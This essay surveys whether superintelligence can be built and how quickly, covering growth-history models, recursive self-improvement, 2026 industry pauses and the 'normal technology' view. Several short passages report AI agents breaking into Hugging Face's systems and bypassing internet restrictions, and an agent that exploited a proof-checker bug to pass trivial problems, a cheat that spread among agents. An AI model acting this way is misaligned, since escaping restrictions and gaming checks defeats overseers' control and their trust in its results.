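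The method can't predict when anyone will build a machine, what it will cost or whether anyone will want it. Failing to find a working design also proves little, because a better designer might find one. *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a lecture by Drexler, claims only that the method answers "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo recommends using the method alongside science and engineering but warns against confusing it with either.

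Drexler's own main application is still disputed. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by guiding molecules into place one reaction at a time. A National Research Council committee that reviewed American nanotechnology research for Congress examined the idea in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It agreed that Drexler's arguments relied on accepted science and suggested that they might belong to the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's. But calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it, and the tools for making these structures did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such factories.

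The physicist Richard Jones points out in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that living cells already contain working machines of this size. Such machines are therefore possible in principle, but cells work quite differently from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible.

Exploratory engineering supports some routes to superintelligence better than others. Tsiolkovsky's equation relates a rocket's performance to its design, but no known equation does this for the intelligence a learning machine will reach. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* applies exploratory engineering to idealised agents based on AIXI that no computer can run. The method fits a copy of the human brain best, because the brain's design already works.

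### When difficulty means never

Needing many achievable steps only delays a technology. Suppose superintelligence requires a hundred separate advances, and each takes 20 years. Even if researchers had to make them one after another, it would arrive in 2,000 years. Bostrom argues that difficulty can block a technology permanently only if the task can't be broken into such steps. The system would have to be enormously complex and intolerant of errors, and engineers would have to be unable to develop it by trial and error or assemble it from separately tested parts.

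Testing modules separately before joining them can greatly improve the odds of building a flawless machine. The National Research Council explains that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a flawless product falls as the number of parts grows. If one part in a million goes in wrong, a machine with ten million parts comes out flawless only about once in 22,000 attempts. Builders could instead make modules of 1,000 parts each, test them, and throw away the faulty ones, about one in a thousand. If they then joined 10,000 good modules with the same error rate, 99 percent of the machines would be flawless, provided the tests caught every fault.

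Complexity is a good reason to expect accidents with advanced AI, but not to think that nobody can build it. Some writers have argued that engineers cannot overcome complexity. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail. Bostrom gives the example of a site that hires more guards, which makes it more likely that attackers can recruit one of them. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten guards and 63 percent with a hundred. But Perrow was writing about systems such as nuclear power stations, which people built and kept running despite accidents.

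The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. This was a reasonable worry about programs that people write line by line, because a single mistake can crash them. But today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training, a kind of automated trial and error, and a neural network usually keeps working if some of its numbers are slightly wrong. AI is also making large conventional programs easier to handle. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that used AI to translate 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Translation is easier than writing a new program because programmers can check the result against the original, but a complexity barrier should still have made it very slow.

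Genewein and colleagues propose a newer candidate for a lasting block, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable, for example, that a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it about science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, single models might stay near the human level. Large groups of models could still achieve more, and a machine that formed its concepts from sensors and experiments might avoid the barrier. Such a machine would have to wait for the experiments, so the abstraction barrier too looks more like a cause of delay than a permanent block.

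Trial and error would fail if the first serious mistake with a superintelligence killed everyone. That is a strong reason for caution, but human extinction would also make the future very different from the present.

### Five routes

A technical obstacle would also have to block every route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes that start from human-level AI, and they expect progress on all four at once. Brain emulation is a fifth route.

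The most familiar route to superintelligence is scaling, which means training and running AI systems with more computing power and data. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips and better algorithms, this has increased the effective supply of computing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. The main uncertainty is how much the extra computing improves the systems' abilities. If a model's prediction errors fell by a tenth with each tenfold increase in computing power, a millionfold increase would cut them by only about 47 percent, and nobody could predict which new abilities would result. High-quality text for training may also run out later this decade. But even if individual systems stopped at the human level, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of them, each running far faster than a person, would amount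 to superintelligence. Reaching it would then depend on whether computing can keep growing for long enough.

Researchers may also need new methods. According to Genewein and colleagues, experts fairly broadly agree that current methods are not enough even for human-level AI. Many teams are trying to add missing abilities such as continual learning. A deeper change, such as hardware that imitates neurons, might greatly reduce the data or energy a system needs. The main uncertainty is that nobody can forecast such a discovery or the new obstacles it would bring.

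Many human-level agents might also form organisations that outperform human ones. Large companies need layers of managers because a human chief executive can't talk to every employee, but a digital one could. It is unclear whether such groups would be much more capable than their members, since today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and hardly at all from specialisation.

Groups of AI agents can also go wrong much as human organisations do. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues gave a group of agents increasingly hard conjectures to prove at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to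 punish the cheats.

AI systems could also improve AI research. They might write better code, design better chips, or generate training data for their successors. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. Groups of agents might divide their work more efficiently and use the savings to run more agents. No historical case shows whether such gains would compound or soon run out. The process would need reliable tests of whether each new system is better, and nobody knows how to test general ability far above the human level.

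Brain emulation would produce an upload by scanning a human brain, reconstructing it and running it on a computer. Engineers would not have to understand intelligence in full, but they would need models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom notes that the coarser the scan and the less computing power available, the better they would need to understand which details matter.

Brain mapping has advanced a lot but is still far from this goal. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A year later the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. These maps also show the brain's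 structure but not its activity. More than thirty years after the worm map appeared, researchers still could not work out the worm's behaviour from it, partly because the map does not show how strongly each connection acts.

If each of the five routes had an independent 50 percent chance of being permanently closed, the probability that all five were closed would be about 3 percent. The true figure could be much higher because the chances are not independent. All five routes depend on plentiful computing power, and the first four start from human-level AI, so anything that ruled out human-level AI would close those four together. But such an obstacle would have to stop engineers forever from matching the human brain, which evolution produced without any plan. Technical difficulty is therefore a good reason to expect delay, but it gives little reason to think superintelligence will never arrive.

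### Choosing not to build it

People might also decide not to build what is physically possible. Bostrom lists what it would take to end technological development permanently. Enough people would have to want this, and the decision would have to bind every country and every secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement would also have to leave the human condition basically unchanged.

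A ban on superintelligence alone would be less demanding, because other technology could keep advancing. But those advances would make the ban harder to enforce. If the cost of a given AI job keeps falling fourfold a year, a hobbyist will be able to afford in ten years a project that only a few giant companies can afford today. Inspectors would need to watch only a few dozen data centres now, but eventually almost everyone, unless the ban also stopped progress in chips and algorithms.

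Competition makes restraint harder still. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which rivalry takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming, which often made people less healthy but fed more of them from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had chosen this for humanity. Superintelligence could spread in the same way if it gives its owners a military or economic advantage. A machine its owners could not control would give them no such advantage, but they might not find that out in time.

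Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. If competition is bound to decide when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

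For example, someone who puts these three probabilities at 80, 70 and 80 percent must assign at least 45 percent to an evolutionary future. The formula gives a minimum because a condition can hold without preventing that future. A world government, for instance, could build superintelligence instead of banning it.

No state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi thinks one might arise by agreement, or by conquest if a single country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to about 95 percent. But if advanced AI caused the acceleration, the world government would form too late to decide whether to build advanced AI.

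Coordination without a ruler has worked on a smaller scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Checking compliance with an agreement on AI would be harder than checking a fishing spot. Assadi recounts a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Software for inspecting data centres could be rigged in the same way. Assadi also discusses remedies, such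 as having each country deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement.

As an example of defensive advantage, Assadi cites the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. Distance protected them from farming societies until ships could reach them. A country that gave up superintelligence would need similar protection from rivals that did not, and it is hard to see what would provide it.

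### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 were a small test of these conditions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools.

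Some industry leaders wanted to go further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed control. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that a slowdown across the industry was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

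These pauses show that companies can very quickly become willing to stop after an accident, which is the first of Bostrom's requirements for a permanent halt. They also show how far the world was from meeting any of Assadi's conditions. There was no world government to extend one company's pause to the others. On 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

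Coordination had begun but was weak. MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) describes an agreement that nobody can enforce in court. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents. Both arrangements are much weaker than the Alanya system, in which every fisher knew the rules and could see whether the others kept them.

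Companies also behaved as if they could not safely ignore their rivals. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By definition, most companies lack a lead large enough to let them pause without falling behind.

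Genewein and colleagues think that a large, visible disaster, or even a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible while it remained technically feasible. They also expect economic and military rivalry to work against any such slowdown. A treaty that kept such a slowdown in place for 50 years would be one of the more durable arms agreements in history. Most current forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive would then be wrong, but the treaty would have covered only half a percent of the next 10,000 years.

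## How fast change could come: growth history and self-improving AI

Even if someone builds a superintelligence, the transformation could take two centuries or two years. One way to estimate its speed is to look at how abruptly economic growth has sped up in the past. Another is to study a feedback loop in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which can then do AI research faster. If this loop makes machine capability grow very rapidly, the result is called an *intelligence explosion*.

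### Foraging, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats history as a series of growth modes. World output doubles at regular intervals within a mode, and the interval becomes much shorter when a new mode begins. Hanson combined population and output estimates going back two million years and found that three modes describe them well.

| Mode | World output doubles every | Dominant from |
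|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming.

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row is for industry at full speed, and the world economy has never grown that fast. In this version of the model, industry and farming support each other, which slows the changeover, and industry had not yet reached full speed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. World output was then doubling about every 15 years. Since then the doubling time has lengthened to about 19 years, so this part of the model has not predicted growth well. A simpler version gives industry a doubling time of 15 years.

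Hanson also suggests how one growth mode replaces another. Some part of the economy often grows much faster than the whole, but it usually slows when it hits limits set by everything around it. Very rarely, a fast-growing activity reorganises the whole economy, which then grows at the new speed. Early farmers multiplied for several thousand years before there were enough of them to affect the world total.

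A new mode could therefore be hard to see in economic statistics until quite late. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. The sector adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, but about nine points seven years later.

If the next step were as large as one of the earlier ones, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year, so growth that fast could not last long. The estimate rests on three past steps, and Hanson admits that one of them, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of foraging societies, is not directly comparable. Three cases show that large jumps can happen, but they are far too few to show that there will be another or to predict its size.

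### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a continuous acceleration in the same history. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

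The old feedback loop between ideas, output and population could produce this pattern because everyone can use the same idea at once. A better plough design helps every farmer, unlike an extra plough, which helps only one.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, it is

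growth rate of *y* = *s* · *y*^*B*

where *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes *T* years, that doubling and all later ones together take

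*T* + 0.68*T* + 0.68²*T* + … ≈ 3.2*T*.

There are infinitely many doublings in this sum, so output on the curve becomes infinite at a definite date.

Roodman's full model includes shocks, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He hoped this might turn the explosion from a certainty into a possibility, but the fitted model still makes an eventual explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

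He does not take the infinity literally, since it conflicts with physics. He suggests that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy could collapse after destroying something it depends on, such as natural resources. An earlier forecast shows why such curves should not be read too literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked later that decade and has since fallen to about 1 percent a year.

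### Poor data and steady growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. Most figures for premodern growth are close to guesses. For instance, a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer uses population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel can tell, come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

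The data are so poor that a modest error can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. By Bostrom's figures, world population grew from 5 million to 200 million in the roughly 8,000 years between the start of farming and the year 1, doubling about every 1,500 years. If it then reached 450 million by 1500, a common estimate, it doubled about every 1,300 years in that period, so growth sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was actually 300 million, the doubling time rose from about 1,350 years to about 2,600, so growth slowed down.

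Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He also found that Kremer's growth model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

In a detailed reply below Garfinkel's essay, a reader agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably useless. But discarding them also removes some evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than the curve predicts. The reader adds that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks like acceleration and fits a few steady rates badly. Models with separate growth modes also have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. This weakens Hanson's finding that his sum of four exponential terms missed the data by 1.8 percent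 on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which had fewer adjustable numbers. Karnofsky, who relies on the accelerating pattern in some of his arguments, calls its fit reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

The most recent data are the best, and they are a bigger problem for the curve. Output per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, at a remarkably steady pace. World output growth accelerated for much longer, but since about 1975 output has taken longer to double. On Roodman's curve without shocks, the time left until the explosion is 1/(*B* × growth rate). That time would have been 28 years in 2019 only if the world economy had been growing by about 6.5 percent a year, but growth had averaged less than 4 percent over the previous two decades.

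Roodman replies that economists have a simple theory of accelerating growth but no equally simple theory of steady growth, which their models usually produce only because the modelers assume it. Population growth, the obvious candidate, does not seem to explain steady growth, because American population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s while growth per person has stayed much the same. He therefore finds it hard to rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from the accelerating trend, or the beginning of a decline.

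Evidence on productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, suggests that growth is not accelerating. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 each year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like Hanson's occasional jumps than a smooth curve.

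Growth has sped up enormously at least once, so forecasters should not treat today's rate as fixed. But the historical record is too poor to predict a date, so 2047 deserves very little weight. Growth could speed up again if machines restarted the feedback loop that broke when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. Machines could do this because a richer economy can build more computers, and better software lets each computer do more research.

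### Research that speeds up research

Suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given computer can do with it, and *L* is the amount of research labour. Economists often describe the progress of research with an equation like this:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^φ · *L*^λ

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If it lies between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate with a fixed number of researchers.

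With human researchers and φ below 1, *A* can keep growing at a steady rate only if *L* keeps growing too. If the number of researchers rises by *n* percent a year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ). If φ and λ are both 0.5, for example, efficiency grows by 1 percent a year when the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year. A country can raise *n* for a while by training more of its people as scientists, but in the long run *n* can't exceed the growth rate of the population.

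Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(φ+λ)

where *k* is another constant. This is the same equation as Roodman's, with φ + λ − 1 in place of *B*. If φ + λ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. If it is below 1, each is longer. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling takes one year.

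| | φ + λ = 0.8 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 115% | 100% | 87% |
| Tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| First twenty together | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 7.7 years |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. These times add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, years. In the left-hand column, the factor is 2^0.2, or 1.15, so progress gradually fizzles out.

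No real quantity becomes infinite, so the right-hand column must become wrong at some point before the eighth year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, so its efficiency can double only once. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve. Genewein and colleagues expect various kinds of friction to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows at what point growth will start to slow.

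Much depends on how much more efficient software can still become. If it could improve a thousandfold, about ten doublings would remain, and they would take under six years with φ + λ at 1.2 and twenty years at 0.8. If it could improve only eightfold, the remaining three doublings would take 2.6 years at 1.2 and 3.5 years at 0.8, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice the difference.

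A loop that falls short of the threshold could still cause a burst of progress, because automation would enlarge the research workforce all at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

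Even if φ + λ is too low for endless acceleration, automating research could still bring a few years of very fast progress. In an invented example, if the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would at first go about 32 times as fast (the square root of 1,000). With φ + λ at 0.8, the pace would halve after every five doublings of efficiency, returning to its pre-automation rate after about 25 doublings. If efficiency had been tripling each year before automation, those 25 doublings would take about four years instead of sixteen. This assumes that the software has that much room to improve and that nothing else slows the new researchers down, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

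Doubling the number of AI copies may also not double the amount of research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implausibly implies that a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might speed up routine experiments without coming up with the most important idea.

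### Loops through chips and factories

AI could also help to design better chips, and the wealth it creates could pay for more chip factories. These loops take longer because better hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately. But the slower loops may be more dependable. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements by researchers who take fast growth seriously, and nobody has been able to test them.

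Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops in one economic model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which nobody has yet achieved.

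The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of a world in which machines can do essentially all work. They found that automating production is a more reliable way to raise growth dramatically than automating research, because machines that can build more machines, like the imaginary robots on Ceres, multiply even if nobody invents anything new. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. An economy of self-copying factories would at first grow exponentially rather than hyperbolically, but if the factories doubled every year, growth would still be fast enough to transform the world within a decade or two.

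### Good's argument and Thorstad's objections

I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The first step in Good's argument is hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs another premise, because the argument allows each improvement to be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better again, which designs one 2.5 percent better, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, yet none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the first.

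In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff discussed how self-improvement might lead to hyperbolic growth. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, a premise that would fill the gap in Good's argument. This is a claim about φ and λ in the equation, and only evidence can show whether it is true.

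Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argued in 2024 that Chalmers and Bostrom had not provided that evidence. He objects to the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this strong needs strong support, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This effect is real, but φ already accounts for it, and the example also supports the other side. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same period the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If research effort had grown as fast as transistor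 counts, progress would have accelerated. However, chips are a favourable case, and transistor counts don't measure intelligence.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. Current AI shows the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. But research could accelerate even while scores rise steadily, if each extra point makes the system much more useful to researchers. Finding out whether it does would require studying research laboratories, because test scores don't measure it.

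His demand for strong evidence is harder to answer, because the historical record that might have supplied it is ambiguous. His other objections concern bottlenecks and limited resources, which could slow the loop even if the returns to research are high. His case is strongest against endless acceleration and much weaker against a burst that stops after ten or twenty doublings, which could be enough to transform the future.

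### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both seem to triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the last quantity they use 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch index. So the product exceeds 1 only if the middle quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

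Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. In a company survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

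However, this result is sensitive to the estimate of how fast software efficiency grows. The 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. With everything else unchanged, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that the engineers' reports imply. An estimate of 2.5-fold raises the threshold to about 18 percent. The calculation gives a reason to think that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the gap between 9 and 15 percent is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

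To study what would happen after full automation, Chan and colleagues use the ratio *r* = λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is (as long as φ is below 1). Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and they agree that present productivity gains are below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though probably approaching it.

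The loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August.

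The companies report all of these figures themselves, and they have an interest in looking advanced. Even honest reports can mislead. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by about 19 percent. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save. The share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor guide to the speed of research, because research involves more than writing code.

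Anthropic also reports finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is consistent with its other figures. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work. But the models still have weaknesses that matter for research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

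A feedback loop could also greatly speed up AI research while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, from the broad ones that drive economic output. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in fields where a machine can check its own results, such as software and mathematics.

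The main studies of the loop share authors, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate groups would. Davidson and Korinek contributed to both the explosive-growth model and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Halperin contributed to both the explosive-growth model and the calculation of the 15 percent threshold. Several of Chan's co-authors work at Anthropic or OpenAI. Better data would help more than another model, because economists can't properly estimate the loop's strength without knowing how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

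## What could keep the change slow

AI research could speed up enormously while the rest of the world changed at its usual pace. Something similar happened with electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little from them until the 1920s. At first they replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed little else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines around the flow of work, which required new factories, new skills and managers who thought differently about production.

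The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course. They argued this in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, and again that September in a guide in their newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant, but they think nobody can predict its social effects even three to five years ahead. Their central claim is that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it, and that putting it to use is slow.

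### Four stages with separate speeds

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, divides the path from invention to social change into four stages and gives an example of each:

- *Methods*: researchers develop large language models.
- *Products*: a company builds a code editor around one.
- *Early adoption*: individuals use the editor to make simple apps.
- *Adaptation*: habits, organisations and laws change, and software becomes extremely personalised.

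Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up the first does little to speed up the last. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they need much longer to learn what it is good for. Adaptation can be the slowest stage because people often have to act together. A hospital, for example, can't decide on its own who is liable when an AI misreads a scan. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

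Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There is reason to be cautious, since one widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

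If this account is right, news about what AI can do should hardly affect anyone's view of how fast society will change. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their argument does not depend on AI ceasing to improve.

### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get theirs more from tools than from biology. A fair comparison would therefore be between an AI system and trained people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the people to keep up in most real tasks. In forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, for example, they think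 chance limits everyone and skilled humans are already close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. It points out that the best known forecasters were pundits in 1980, then a few exceptional amateurs, then teams of such amateurs with software, and that each could have looked like the limit of forecasting ability at the time. It also cites a mock-academic paper that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human, arguing that a person standing on a train is taller than the train.

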